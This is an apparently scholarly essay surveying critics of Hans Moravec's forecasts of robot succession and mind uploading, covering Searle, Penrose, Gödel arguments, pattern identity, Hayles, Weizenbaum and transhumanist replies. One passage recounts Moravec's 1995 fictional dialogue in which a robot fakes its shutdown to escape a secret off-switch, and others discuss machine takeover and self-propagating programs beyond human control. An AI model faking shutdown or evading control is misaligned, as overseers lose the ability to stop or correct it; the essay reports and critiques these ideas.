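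The philosopher John Searle, of the University of California at Berkeley, held that computation alone does not produce consciousness. He thought a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does, since the brain is a physical system that obeys mathematical equations, and that the simulation could control a robot just as a person would, but that it would feel and understand nothing. Later in 1990 Searle restated the position in a letter to The New York Review of Books, after another reviewer had taken him to mean that computers cannot be conscious because they are made of transistors. He denied this and wrote that particular processes in the brain cause consciousness, and that any other conscious system would need the relevant causal powers too.

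If Searle is right, Moravec's forecast could come true in every outward way, conceivably within the forty years, and still be a disaster. People would give up their authority and even their bodies to machines that experienced nothing. Penrose called the future of consciousness in that case "a dismal one". Waldrop had already noticed that Moravec's robots could hardly be heirs unless they were conscious.

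Penrose agreed with Searle that computation does not produce consciousness, but went further, arguing that conscious thought depends on physical processes that no computer can simulate. On this view, computers would never achieve "genuine understanding, insight, or intelligence", however fast they became. They would remain subordinate to people, who would continue to supply the guidance and motivation.

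| Position | Can a computer do what a brain does? | Would it be conscious? | What happens to the succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | Yes | Yes | Conscious machines replace people |
| Searle's | Yes | No | Unconscious machines rule |
| Penrose's | No | No | Computers stay subordinate |

Something could obey exact laws and yet be impossible for a computer to simulate. Penrose (1990), summarising his book for the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, explained that a mathematical rule can fix an outcome even when no step-by-step procedure exists for working it out. In one known example, a list of rules allows you to swap certain short strings of letters for others wherever they occur, and you want to know whether one given string can ever turn into another. The answer is always yes or no, but no single program can give the right answer in every case.

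Penrose suspected that physics contains something similar. He looked for it in the gap between the quantum behaviour of atoms and the ordinary behaviour of objects like cricket balls, and proposed that the brain uses it. He admitted that most physicists apparently saw no need for a new theory there.

This is an objection about feasibility, and a far more ambitious one than any earlier reviewer's. It applies only to computers as people now understand them, so it does not show that machines will always stay subordinate. In the summary, Penrose allowed that a device might harness the noncomputable physics directly, although he preferred not to call it a machine and thought nobody yet knew how to design one, even in principle. Such a device could presumably think and could replace people, so his position rules out Moravec's route and dates but leaves succession possible.

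### Whether awareness could fade during the operation

Penrose quoted Moravec's account of downloading at length. He found it horrific, but he accepted that others might not, and that volunteers would come forward if the operation ever looked practical. He pointed out that many parts of the cortex do such subtle work that a person might well not notice when a small part stopped working. In his view, awareness would disappear as the surgeon removed more of the brain, whatever the computer went on to do. Less of the conscious self would remain to notice each loss, so the later losses might be even harder to detect than the early ones.

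Moravec had tried to guard against this with the push-button, which lets the patient compare each layer of tissue with its replacement. Penrose quoted this passage but did not say exactly why the comparison would fail.

If the program is slightly wrong, the patient may not notice the difference, much as people don't notice the blind spot in each eye. The button lets the patient compare each layer with its replacement, but not the whole original brain with the whole computer, so many differences too small to notice could add up to a large one. By the end, the surgeon has also thrown away the tissue that might have held the memory of how things used to feel.

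A perfect program makes the test useless in another way, because the patient will report no difference whether or not some awareness has gone. The rest of the brain, including the parts that control speech, receives exactly the signals the living tissue would have sent, and by the last layer the program itself is producing the report.

A defender of Moravec could ask what it would be like to be the patient halfway through the operation. If awareness did not follow the pattern of signals, this person would reason clearly, remember everything and sincerely describe the bright lights of the operating theatre, while experiencing almost nothing. It is hard to believe that anyone could be so badly mistaken about their own experience, and readers who agree have some reason to think that awareness goes wherever the pattern goes. But this reason comes from reflecting on the case, and a patient who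 actually pressed the button would not strengthen it.

The argument also fits awkwardly with Penrose's own position. If conscious thought depends on processes that no computer can simulate, the program should fail to match the tissue somewhere, and the surgeon should notice the mismatch when comparing the two. Searle's position makes unnoticed fading much easier to explain. Penrose also wrote as if parts of the brain would merely stop working, in which case the volunteer might notice nothing but the volunteer's family would. Moravec's surgeon replaces each part.

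Even so, Penrose had found a weakness. Moravec offered the button as an assurance, but it would reassure a patient who was disappearing just as much.

Penrose's objection about consciousness leads to one about survival. In his account, the patient dies because the computer is not conscious, rather than because it is a different person. Penrose accepted part of the case for pattern identity. He wrote that if all the particles in a person's body changed places with matching particles from the bricks of the person's house, nothing would have happened. But he added that quantum mechanics does not allow anyone to copy a quantum state without destroying the information in the original. If awareness depends on such a state, a mind might be able to move, but it could not leave backup copies, and the machine could never produce Moravec's two identical travellers.

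Penrose also saw a difficulty in Moravec's suggestion that the sensory and motor parts of the brain may have a million times the effective computing power of the conscious part. He asked how, if computation produces consciousness, only the part with less computing power could be conscious. A supporter of strong AI can answer that consciousness depends on running the right program rather than on the amount of computing, but Moravec would then have to say what makes a program the right one.

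### Spiders, dates and the dead

Moravec reckoned that the robots of the 1950s behaved like bacteria and that those of the late 1980s had control systems comparable to those of spiders. In The New York Review of Books, Penrose remarked that he would like to see a spider-sized robot spin a web. He objected more seriously to the word "equivalence". Nobody expects a spider to perform the huge calculations that scientists give to computers, he argued, because its nervous system is specialised for the few things it must do to survive and reproduce. A general-purpose computer that could do those things could also do vastly more, so it would have to be enormously superior to a spider to be "equivalent" to one in Moravec's sense.

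This is a good point about vocabulary, but it barely weakens the forecast. Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to do the retina's job, so his figure already allowed for a general-purpose machine's inefficiency, at least in vision. Penrose's point even makes the succession look more abrupt, because a machine that had only just matched people at their best skills would already be far ahead of them at arithmetic and much else.

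Penrose called Moravec's argument for his dates, which was based on the retina, more sophisticated and careful than that of more rashly optimistic forecasters, who reasoned from the fact that transistors are a million times faster than neurons. He doubted that the argument was strong, because scientists knew too little about what the parts of the brain do. But he wrote that for anyone who accepted strong AI, Moravec's case "might not be an absurdly unreasonable one", although forty years might be too short.

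Penrose objected mildly to Moravec's timing but relied little on that objection. He mainly disputed the premise of strong AI. Had he accepted it, he would apparently have expected a takeover too, though perhaps somewhat later than Moravec did.

Penrose was much harder on Moravec's idea that future computers might reconstruct historical figures, including their awareness, from all the surviving information about them. Moravec noted that computers already predict the paths of planets and spacecraft, and argued that later ones could run the equations of physics backwards and recover every detail of the past. Penrose called this "a total misconception". He wrote that no conceivable increase in computer power would make it possible, and that nobody could know the physical state of the world accurately enough to begin.

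Astronomers need only a few numbers to describe a planet's motion, and small errors in those numbers have little effect for a long time. But to recover what somebody was thinking in 1750, a computer would have to start from the present positions and motions of an immense number of particles and trace all their collisions in reverse. A tiny error at the start would soon spoil the result.

Moravec (1992) returned to the idea in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, a talk to librarians, but no longer relied on running physics backwards. He imagined vast future minds that occasionally think about the human past in such detail that the people they remember are alive again inside the thought. Some of these memories might be accurate, he wrote, and others "artistically enhanced". He thought the present moment is almost certainly taking place inside such a thought, and most likely never physically happened.

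This version avoids Penrose's objection but loses most of the original's appeal. Moravec's own standard is that a person survives if their pattern continues, and an invented pattern doesn't continue anyone's life.

Penrose listed other ideas that he thought went far beyond the science. Moravec had imagined that creatures inside the Game of Life, a mathematical game run on a computer, might become self-aware, talk to their programmer and escape into our world. He had also described a "doomsday computer" that destroys whole universes as it works. Penrose would not have objected to these ideas as science fiction, which he thought could be useful and fun. Moravec seems to have known roughly where science ended and science fiction began. According to *Hans P. Moravec*, eight months before the book came out he had published pieces on superdense computers and on "Time and Alternity by Computer"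 in a Baen Books collection, under the joint title "Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction".

### Information systems beyond human control

The passage that comes closest to a warning is about computer viruses, which were new enough in 1990 for Penrose to explain them to readers of The New York Review of Books. He explained that malicious programmers wrote them, that they spread when people copied infected programs, and that some wiped every infected disc on a set date, such as Friday the thirteenth. Other programmers were writing "antibodies" to stop them, so an arms race had already begun.

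Penrose thought computer viruses could become even harder to control if they started to mutate. The versions that copied themselves best would multiply, and natural selection would operate inside computer systems with nobody in charge. Moravec had written that "the fun has just begun". Penrose replied that he found it "alarming" that Moravec viewed with "equanimity" a future in which people finally lose all control over such systems.

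Penrose wrote that natural selection among living things is stable and effective, if ruthless, but has had thousands of millions of years of practice. He found it almost inconceivable that anyone could ever trust its counterpart in computers. If he was right, people cannot count on that counterpart to produce the worthy descendants Moravec expected. This makes the passage an objection about danger. Moravec himself forecast the loss of control, so merely disliking it would only dispute whether his forecast was desirable. Waldrop had come close to a danger objection with his robot soldiers, but those would have been following orders.

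Penrose did not say what mutating programs might do to people, how likely he thought it was, or what anyone should do about it. His paragraph on them takes up about a twentieth of the review, and immediately after it he turned to his main complaint, about fact and speculation. His comparison with biology is also rather odd. Natural selection's long history hasn't made it safe for any particular species, since most of the species it has produced are extinct.

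Still, the worry about viruses holds on all three of Penrose's positions, because a program can spread without being conscious or understanding anything. He had begun the review by saying that if minds go beyond computation, people may expect computers always to remain subservient. A mutating virus that nobody could stop would not be subservient, even though it would be no cleverer than a germ. Penrose did not connect this passage with the one on viruses. Elsewhere he called computers our future "masters" and wrote of a "computer takeover", but there he was describing what Moravec predicted.

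### The replies on the newsgroups

Readers were arguing about the review online before the cover date of the issue it appeared in. One discussion took place on sci.nanotech, a newsgroup about building machines out of molecules, whose moderator signed himself JoSH. He had already posted his own review of *The Emperor's New Mind* there on 6 January. *MY review of Penrose* (JoSH, 1990) praised the book's honesty and recommended it for its physics, but argued that Penrose was wrong about minds.

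JoSH then discussed the review of *Mind Children*. He called himself a "candidate uploader" and said that Searle's position did not frighten him, because he regarded it as a rationalisation of a human-centred view of knowledge. He had more respect for Penrose because he thought Penrose had posed a testable hypothesis: "if we can build 'em smart, he's wrong."

Alan Lovejoy, who worked for AT&T Paradyne in Florida, replied on 25 January in *Re: Review of Penrose's review of Moravec* (Lovejoy, 1990). He asked why a natural brain should be able to use some physical process that an artificial one could not, and what law of nature would stop engineers from building brains, given that evolution has built them. He suggested that some people have a deep emotional need to believe that their brains are magical.

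JoSH added a correction underneath, pointing out that Penrose had explicitly allowed that somebody might build an artificial mind once physicists had discovered the missing phenomenon. Penrose denied only that present computers were machines of that kind. JoSH thought the remark about magic applied better to Searle.

Tom Easton gave a similar explanation in his 1997 email review, *Moravec's Mind Age*. He wrote that science fiction readers find Moravec's ideas enchanting while others find them terrifying, and that this explains some of the reactions, even from someone as eminent as Penrose. Easton may have been right about the feeling, since Penrose had admitted to being horrified. But this doesn't answer Penrose's arguments, because their merit doesn't depend on how he felt.

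Lovejoy was more persuasive about consciousness. He thought people's real fear, which they state badly, is that engineers will build machines that behave exactly like people but feel nothing. Since behaviour is the only test anyone has, the engineers might never find out. JoSH's experiment of building smart machines would therefore settle whether machines can be intelligent, but not whether they are conscious.

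Lovejoy suggested looking at more than behaviour. He believed that other people are conscious, partly on the grounds that they resemble him, and he argued that an artificial brain that used the same mechanisms, structures and processes as a natural one would almost certainly be conscious too. This is sensible, but it gives little reason to think that Moravec's patients would be conscious, since they would end up as programs on a computer with no neurons.

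JoSH replied that Penrose had also said computers would never achieve understanding, insight or intelligence, and that people could check this objectively whether or not the machines were conscious. Penrose might have avoided this objection by specifying "genuine" understanding, since he could always deny that a clever machine's understanding was genuine. But in his summary he claimed that computation could never properly simulate even the outward signs of consciousness. He guessed that, at least in the foreseeable future, no computer of the present kind would properly pass Turing's test, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. JoSH had read him fairly, though Penrose admitted to being vague about what counted as a proper pass.

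On comp.ai, a newsgroup about artificial intelligence, posters debated whether Penrose's position made sense. Ken Presting had argued that computers can carry out logical deductions, so if a future state can be predicted from a past one at all, a computer can predict it as well as a physicist can. Radford Neal, of the University of Toronto, replied on 3 March that this argument showed a lack of imagination, because Penrose denied that computers can reproduce everything mathematicians do when they establish new truths.

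Neal (1990), in *Re: Another letter to the New York Review*, then described what it would be like for Penrose to be right. Suppose Penrose announces that he can solve the puzzle about strings of letters, which mathematicians call the word problem for semigroups. People send him examples, and the time he takes grows at a reasonable rate as they get longer. Whenever someone later establishes the answer, he turns out to have been right, even when the answer is yes but the chain of swaps is extremely complex, or when it is no and only a subtle argument can show it. Neal thought it would then be quite reasonable to conclude that Penrose could do something noncomputable, and that the laws of physics must be noncomputable too.

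Neal was defending only the coherence of Penrose's view. The evidence he imagined would not prove the view true, since a very good program could also produce any finite list of correct answers. But his scenario does work as a reply to Presting, because it could happen and would count in Penrose's favour.

### Gödel's theorem and Moravec's answers

Penrose believed that mathematicians already do something no computer can, and his best-known evidence was a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that, for any fixed set of rules a computer might follow to certify statements about numbers, one can use the rules themselves to construct a statement that amounts to "these rules cannot certify this statement". If the rules certified this statement, it would be false. So if the rules never certify a falsehood, they can't certify it, and it is therefore true.

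Penrose concluded that anyone who follows this reasoning has recognised a truth that the rules cannot prove, and that the same holds for any other set of rules. He inferred that mathematical understanding cannot consist in following rules, and that the brain must use physics that no computer can imitate.

The usual reply is that the reasoning shows only that the statement is true if the rules never yield a falsehood, and a computer can prove that much too. To conclude that the statement is true, a person has to know that the rules contain no mistakes. It may be reasonable to claim this knowledge about a short list of axioms, but it is much less reasonable for whatever rules a human brain follows, since nobody has ever seen a list of them and people often believe things that are false.

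JoSH had made the point briefly in January 1990, when he accused Penrose of the "superhuman human" fallacy. He wrote that there are statements people can't decide either, and that the human mind is neither complete nor consistent. John McCarthy joined in that June with a draft review of *The Emperor's New Mind* for the magazine *Reason*, in which a computer program argues with Penrose about Gödel (McCarthy 1990).

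Most reviewers of *The Emperor's New Mind* rejected its conclusions. According to *Has Penrose Disproved A.I.?*, which is hostile to Penrose, they tended to praise the book's writing and originality but dispute one or more of its main theses. The article describes the few who agreed with him as people who had always thought artificial intelligence bogus and had paid little attention to his specific arguments.

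Moravec wrote to Penrose in February 1990, the month of the review. An eight-page letter, probably the same one, was published in 1992 as *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* in *Thinking robots, an aware internet, and cyberpunk librarians*. That collection came from a librarians' programme at which the novelists Bruce Sterling and David Brin also spoke. The library records contain no summary of the letter, so a review Moravec wrote in 1995 is the best evidence of how he answered Penrose.

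That review was of Penrose's next book, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), which contains a dialogue set in the future between a man named Albert Imperator and a robot he has supposedly created. The robot belongs to a society of robots that certifies mathematical proofs by a single procedure, and it insists that the society never makes mistakes. Albert confronts it with the Gödel statement for that procedure. The robot becomes unhinged and claims to be a messenger of god, and Albert shuts it down with a secret control.

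The philosopher David Chalmers invited Moravec to review the book for the journal *Psyche*, and Moravec responded with a sequel to the dialogue, *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (Moravec, 1995). In the sequel, the robot wakes up, having only pretended to shut down, and Albert turns out to be Penrose in a mask. Penrose is now very old, and the robots keep rejuvenating him because they are fond of him. His birthday is their biggest holiday, since his failure to defend human superiority persuaded the world to accept intelligent machines.

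The robot's teasing includes an argument that it can assert the society's Gödel statement as easily as Penrose can, by using a proof system of its own. Penrose answers that this system must have a Gödel statement too, which he can see is true but the robot cannot prove. The robot replies with the sentence "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." If he believes it, he is in error, so the sentence is true, but he can't say so without contradiction, as the robot can.

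Moravec had his version of Penrose object that the robot's sentence is just the liar paradox, and the objection is fair. Gödel's statement is about what a fixed set of rules can prove, which has an exact meaning. The robot's sentence is about error, and therefore about truth, and sentences about their own truth may have no definite meaning.

The robot has a better reply, which is that Penrose has never written out the society's Gödel statement either. He has named it and outlined how to derive it from a program that has grown through decades of machine learning and that nobody could read in a lifetime. Since he can't read the program's rules, he can't guarantee that they contain no mistakes, and without that guarantee he can't tell that the statement is true.

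The robot also argues that a reasoner can benefit from mistakes, and it cites a real program that Herbert Gelernter wrote in the 1950s to prove theorems from Euclid's geometry. Before attempting a proof, the program drew a diagram in numbers and measured it, and it gave up if the theorem failed in the diagram. Rounding errors sometimes made equal lines come out unequal, so the diagrams could contradict one another, but using them still made the program far better at finding proofs.

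Moravec thought human intuition has similar strengths and weaknesses. This is the most useful idea in the piece because it shows how a computer could have a substitute for intuition. It also suggests why a good mathematician, human or mechanical, might not be the error-free reasoner that the argument from Gödel requires.

Moravec had much less to say about awareness. When his fictional Penrose complains that the robot lacks understanding, the robot replies that its model of Penrose had predicted the complaint. But a machine could predict every word a person says without experiencing anything, so this does not answer the argument that awareness might fade. In his 1992 talk, Moravec described electronic parts replacing a brain bit by bit and simply stated that "our thoughts and awareness continue".

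Moravec continued the joke. Bryan Moss (1999), writing to a mailing list about uploading, mentioned that *Robot* includes a small comic strip featuring "a certain Roger".

In the 1995 dialogue, the Penrose character also warns that machine thinking will sooner or later "lead to a bad end", but the robot ignores this and returns to Gödel. Moravec had already removed the original dialogue's one safeguard, the secret control, by having the robot fake its shutdown. The human in his story can't switch the machine off and owes his long life to its affection, which Moravec treated as comedy.

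## Survival as a pattern: scholars and enthusiasts between the books

Penrose thought that a patient who went through downloading would die because the computer would not be conscious. Even if he was wrong and the finished program thinks and feels just as the patient did, it might still be somebody else. This is the body-identity view, which Moravec had tried to answer in his 1986 essay, two years before *Mind Children*. He wrote that people who hold this view may accept that the copying will work but take no comfort from the adventures that "a self-deluded imposter" will have under their name.

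### What stays the same in a living body

One of Moravec's arguments for pattern identity is that the matter in a body changes while the person remains, so the person can't be the matter. People eat and excrete, new cells replace dead ones, and even long-lived cells slowly rebuild their parts. John Filiss, who set out to rebut Moravec in *Pattern Identity*, thought this was Moravec's best argument and allowed that it had some truth.

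The argument from metabolism proves less than Moravec needed. Metabolism swaps carbon atoms for other carbon atoms, which suggests that it doesn't matter which atoms a person has. Downloading replaces living tissue with a program, so Moravec also had to show that the kind of material doesn't matter. Filiss complained that the theory ignores chemistry: "Different substance, different pattern." A defender could answer that the program can include whatever chemistry turns out to be important, and Moravec's surgeon does map the brain's chemistry before writing the program. Biologists would have to determine whether the map left out anything essential, and nobody could have done that in 1988.

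Filiss also pointed out that patterns change. Somebody who loses a thousand neurons to drugs has a different pattern but is obviously the same person. So if changes in matter prove that a person isn't matter, changes in pattern ought to prove that a person isn't a pattern. Moravec could reply that the pattern only has to change gradually, and he did write that even an immortal can keep no more than "a limited continuity over the short run". But a living body also changes gradually, so someone who believes that people are their bodies could give the same reply.

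Moravec's other main argument rests on the operation itself. The surgeon replaces the brain one thin layer at a time while the patient stays awake, and it is hard to believe that removing any one layer kills the patient. If no step ends the person, the person must still be there at the end. Penrose had already suggested that awareness could instead fade too gradually for the patient to notice. Filiss added that staying awake proves nothing, because the replacement parts imitate the originals well enough that the neighbouring cells respond as before.

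Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and enthusiast for such technology, found a difficulty that doesn't depend on fading. *Who am I + What am I* compares gradual replacement with a case in which the old and new versions of a person exist side by side, so the new version is plainly not the old one. Gradual replacement ends with the equivalent of that new version and no old one, so Kurzweil concluded that it "also means the end of me". But he noted that his own body replaces its material all the time. By the same reasoning, he would constantly be giving way to someone who merely resembled him. He left the puzzle open.

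One possible reply is that history matters, because an unbroken process connects the gradual patient to the past but not a copy made in the next room. Moravec couldn't use this reply, because he thought that a single quick scan would work just as well and that "a faithful copy is exactly as good as the original". The slow operation persuades people by preserving a continuity that is unnecessary under his theory, so a reader who would trust it has no reason yet to trust the quick scan.

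### One traveller and two arrivals

The quick method also leads to the hardest case for pattern identity, which Moravec presented with an imaginary matter transmitter. The machine scans a traveller, takes the body apart and sends a description to a receiver, which builds the same arrangement from local atoms. On the body-identity view this kills the traveller, but Moravec held that the traveller's pattern moves along the beam and the traveller arrives safely. The difficulty for his view arises if two receivers pick up the message.

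Suppose Ann steps into the transmitter at nine o'clock, and a minute later a woman steps out of each of two receivers in different cities. If Ann has survived as both women, they are the same person. But by five past nine one has stubbed her toe and the other hasn't, and a single person can't be both in pain and not in pain. So they are two people, and Ann can't be identical to both. Neither has a better claim than the other to be Ann. That leaves the possibility that Ann is neither of them and died at nine o'clock. Yet if the second receiver had been switched off, Moravec would have said that she survived. It seems very odd that whether Ann is alive in one city should depend on a switch in another.

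Moravec answered by comparing a person to a message. He typed the sentence "I am not jelly" and asked how many messages there were after it had been copied through his computer and into thousands of printed books. He thought it "most useful" to say there was only one, which would last until every copy was gone and everyone had forgotten it. Likewise, there is one Ann in two places at the moment of arrival, and she becomes two people only as her copies have different experiences. Moravec thought that deciding how far they must diverge was about as hard as deciding when a fetus becomes a person.

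This removes the contradiction, since the two women are never both one person and different from each other, but it creates another problem. Moravec wrote that a person-message which "evolves for a while" becomes a different person. Taken literally, that applies to everyone. A woman who stays at home for a year also has new experiences, and nobody thinks a different person has replaced her. If a year of change doesn't end her, it shouldn't end Ann in either city, so Ann is again two people who are not each other.

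Moravec could escape by giving up the idea that survival is all or nothing, and he partly did. He wrote that someone who dies soon after making a backup tape loses only what has happened since, so "most of you would be saved". On this view there is no further fact about which of the two women is really Ann, and all that matters is how much of her carries on. The position is consistent and may be right, but it is less than he seemed to promise when he wrote that if the process is preserved, he is preserved.

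In a different reply to Moravec, the original survives the copying. Suppose the machine scans Ann without harming her and builds a copy next door. A technician then tells her that the copy is awake and well and that he is about to kill her painlessly. If he acts quickly enough, Moravec's theory implies that nobody dies. Ann would probably object even if she believed the copy was perfect. Moravec called such fear an "evolutionary hangover from your one-copy past" and compared it to the fear of flying. But the fear of flying is mistaken because the passenger will almost certainly survive the flight. Ann can take comfort only if she already believes that the copy is her, which is what the two sides disagree about.

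Filiss thought Moravec's mistake was the comparison with messages. He argued that a sentence is a symbol, which people can reproduce endlessly because it only stands for something. The real and unique thing was the thinking that led Moravec to write it. Burning one copy of a book does the sentence no harm, but Ann, unlike a copy of a book, has something to lose.

### How much counts as the pattern

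Moravec was also vague about which pattern has to continue. His surgeon copies the brain in fine detail, but the 1986 essay also describes a computer, worn like a pair of glasses, that monitors its owner for most of a lifetime and learns to predict every response. It can soon fool the owner's friends on the telephone. When the owner dies, it moves into a mechanical body and takes over the owner's life. This machine has copied only behaviour and perhaps some brainwaves, so most people would call it an impersonator, however good it was.

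He was equally unconcerned about how the program works inside. He expected future engineers to find shortcuts through the program that simulates a person, until nothing in it corresponded to any particular part of a brain. These would be like the shortcut the mathematician Friedrich Gauss found as a boy when he had to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw that they form fifty pairs that each add up to 101, and so got 5,050 without adding them one by one. Moravec wrote that the person would remain intact because the soul lies "in the mathematical equivalence". But if the shortcuts skip steps in which the person would have felt something, it is not obvious that the simulated person would still feel it.

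Moravec took the idea further than most of his readers would. If a person is a mathematical pattern, a description of them in a book might be enough for them to survive, provided a vast intelligence read the book and worked out what happens next. He then asked whether anybody needs to read it, since the person's future experiences are already implicit in the description. He didn't think this was "mere sophistry", but he stopped there. If it were true, nobody would need a robot surgeon to survive, because every pattern would exist for ever whether or not a machine ran it.

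Near the end of the essay he wrote that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry on alone or with transcribed human minds, because competition would shape the survivors until nobody could tell the two outcomes apart. By his own account, then, downloading would only delay people's disappearance.

### Hayles and the lost body

The most influential reply to all this came from N. Katherine Hayles, an English professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who also had a degree in chemistry. In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999) says her book began with "a roboticist's dream that struck me as a nightmare". She had been enjoying the robots in *Mind Children* when she came to the passage on downloading. She wondered how someone as intelligent as Moravec could believe that a mind can be separated from its body. She also didn't see why anyone would expect consciousness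 to stay the same in an entirely different medium, even if the separation were possible.

Her summary of the operation isn't quite fair. She wrote that the surgeon "purees the human brain in a kind of cranial liposuction" and that the patient then "wakens" inside a computer. Moravec's surgeon tests a program for each layer before removing the tissue, and his patient never loses consciousness, a detail that half of his case for survival depended on.

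To explain how the idea had become believable, Hayles went back to the 1940s, when the engineer Claude Shannon worked out how to measure information. His measure depends on how probable a message is among those the sender might have chosen, not on what the message means or what carries it. This makes it useful to a telephone company. Hayles argued that people then came to imagine information as a bodiless fluid that could flow between materials without changing. In the 1950s Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, suggested that it was theoretically possible to telegraph a human being. In *Wrestling with Transhumanism*, a later essay for the website Metanexus, she repeated that others had stretched Shannon's idea far beyond its original purpose.

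Hayles also proposed calling the operation the "Moravec test," as a successor to the Turing test. Turing's test was meant to show that machines can think, and Moravec's that they can hold a human consciousness. The name gives the operation too much credit, since a real test can fail and Moravec chose the result when he wrote the story.

The history can't show that Moravec was wrong, because an idea that began as a convenience for engineers can still be true of minds. Hayles's more direct argument was that the human body carries a long evolutionary history, which affects people "at every level of thought and action" and which intelligent machines don't share. This is a good reason to expect a mind without a body to think differently, but it is less of a problem for a downloaded mind with an accurate artificial body.

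Moravec had already conceded part of her point in his 1992 talk to librarians. He said that a person floating in the dark and silence of a sensory deprivation tank begins to hallucinate after twelve hours, so a downloaded human would always need at least the illusion of a body. He estimated that a mind equivalent to a human brain would take fewer than 10¹⁵ bits of storage, and that a simulated body with its surroundings might take a thousand times more. Because this simulation would use nearly all of the storage, he expected people to cut back on it.

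Moravec predicted that uploaded people would first simplify the simulated body, then replace some of their innermost mental processes with programs bought from artificial intelligences. The result would be a wonderful mind that "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Filiss quoted this passage in his essay, which also circulated as *Uploading*, and commented, "So much, incidentally, for pattern-identity." The theory never promised that people would survive the replacement of their pattern, so the passage doesn't quite refute it. But it does suggest that people who paid for the operation would be under pressure to give up the pattern they had wanted to preserve.

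Hayles doubted that consciousness would come through downloading unchanged, but she didn't argue that the patient would die. Her stronger objection, that downloading is undesirable, doesn't depend on pattern identity being false. She feared a culture of people who treat their bodies as "fashion accessories", and hoped instead for one that accepts that human life is finite and belongs to a material world.

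By "posthuman" Hayles meant, roughly, a person so closely joined to intelligent machines that the boundary stops mattering, and she found some versions of that exhilarating. Weiss, in *Posthuman Pleasures*, a review of her book, noted that for Hayles the fight is over which posthuman future people will get. She thought Moravec wasn't radical enough in one respect, because his patient is still the self of traditional liberal philosophy, a rational mind that owns its body and now uses technology to make itself immortal.

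She also noticed that Moravec expected machines to displace people, and asked why anyone shouldn't resist such a posthuman future. She quoted the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who saw no reason why machines shouldn't "take over, enslave us, quite happily". But she used the remark to illustrate the pessimism she found in Moravec, and did not ask how likely a machine takeover was or how anyone might prevent it.

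### Dery and Weizenbaum on the price of leaving the body

Mark Dery, a critic of technology and popular culture, had earlier covered some of the same subjects in *Escape Velocity*. He explored a high-tech underground that included would-be cyborgs who thought the body obsolete and dreamed of downloading their minds, an outlook he called "a theology of the ejector seat". According to *Countering cyber desire*, a favourable review in RealTime, he counted Moravec among its self-deluding utopians.

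Dery felt the attraction, though. In a reply to readers that doesn't mention Moravec, he asked who hasn't dreamed of flying bodiless through cyberspace with all human knowledge in mind. He held back because of Charles Platt's novel *The Silicon Man*, in which a man downloaded against his will realises that he will never again hold his wife and child in arms of flesh. This objection is about desirability, since the man has plainly survived and his survival makes him miserable. Moravec's patients at least choose the operation, and they get new bodies with which to hold their children.

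Joseph Weizenbaum's objection was much angrier. Platt had reported that Weizenbaum thought *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and Weizenbaum explained what he meant in Pörksen's interview *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, published in German in 2000. Weizenbaum, who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy in 1936, had accused Moravec of aiming at a "final solution to the question of humanity". Pörksen told him he didn't see the purpose of the analogy.

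Weizenbaum replied that he didn't imagine Moravec practising the Hitler salute. He feared the picture of human beings as mere information-processing machines that a robot could replace. The Nazis had made it easier to murder Jews by describing them as vermin, and he thought that machine metaphors also destroy respect for people and make the end of humanity seem bearable. He wasn't afraid of the robots themselves. He expected them to take many generations to build, if anyone could build them at all, and he saw little point in arguing about feasibility.

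The comparison with Nazism is unfair to Moravec, who proposed comfortable pensions and a voluntary operation, although he did deliberately make the end of humanity sound bearable. Pörksen also pointed out that people have long compared the heart to a pump and the body to clockwork without this leading to massacres. Weizenbaum said that he had no quarrel with such comparisons until somebody added the words "nothing more than". That criticism does apply to Moravec, who dismissed everything but the pattern as jelly and blamed the survival objection on people's attachment to an "irreplaceable piece of meat".

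Weizenbaum also argued that no machine could ever be human, because every person is the result of an individual history and a machine's history would be different. This argument works well against robots, but less clearly against a downloaded person, who would remember the same childhood as the patient. Weizenbaum could have answered that remembering a childhood is not the same as having had one, but he would then have needed an argument against pattern identity, which he didn't give.

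Weizenbaum and Hayles would have been uneasy allies. In an earlier book, Weizenbaum had insisted that people must not hand judgment over to computers. Hayles discussed this argument and disagreed, because she thought that conscious human beings had never been in control and that people and machines already share the work of thinking.

### The enthusiasts and the cancelled sequel

Moravec's warmest audience was the Extropy Institute, an organisation of transhumanists, who hope to overcome human limits, including death, through technology. Its magazine, *Extropy*, printed his talk to librarians in 1993. His paper "The Age of Robots" appeared in the proceedings of the institute's first conference in April 1994. Two years later the institute's president, Max More, interviewed him for *Rage*. More warned readers of a mailing list that they would find the magazine on the rack with other "fleshmags"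 (More, 1996, *Moravec interview in Rage*).

Several enthusiasts had objections. Filiss quotes a 1992 *Extropy* article in which David Ross argued that patients who were unconscious during the transfer could not be sure beforehand that they would survive it, which would make Moravec's quick scan a gamble. Ross also pointed out that a faster computer isn't necessarily more intelligent. He thought an intelligent program could run on the simplest machine with enough memory, though it would think slowly. If so, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power indicates how fast a machine could think, but not when anyone will know how to write the program. John McCarthy had held much the same view at Stanford.

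Another contributor, Ralph Merkle, suggested that the surgeons get around the shortage of volunteers by waiting until the patient had died. He imagined a scientist asking the finished program whether it thought it wasn't itself, and the program answering, "Nope, I'm me." Filiss objected that even a simple program could avoid contradicting itself, so the answer showed nothing about who was speaking.

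Platt was sympathetic to Moravec and wrote a long profile of him for *Wired* in 1995, but he also pressed him on whether robot companies would cheat and steal. The hostile critics Hayles, Dery and Weizenbaum did not raise this danger.

During these years Moravec was trying to finish a sequel. In 1992 he told readers of an online newsgroup that it was called *The Age of Mind* and that Bantam should publish it in about a year, if he worked "a little harder than thus far". Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* gave early 1994 as the expected date. By about 1995, when Easton received the manuscript, the title was *Mind Age: Transcendence Through Robots*. Bantam then cancelled the book. Easton didn't say why, but by April 1997 he had heard that another publisher was about to bring it out.

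In the manuscript's last chapter, Moravec answered nine objections to machine intelligence, following the list in Alan Turing's 1950 paper. They include the claims that machines have no souls, that they have no inner experience, and that thinking machines can't be possible because the consequences would be too dreadful. As Easton lists them, none concerns the survival of a downloaded person, probably because Turing had asked only whether machines can think. Dread appears only as a bad reason for disbelief, although someone could dread thinking machines because they believe them possible.

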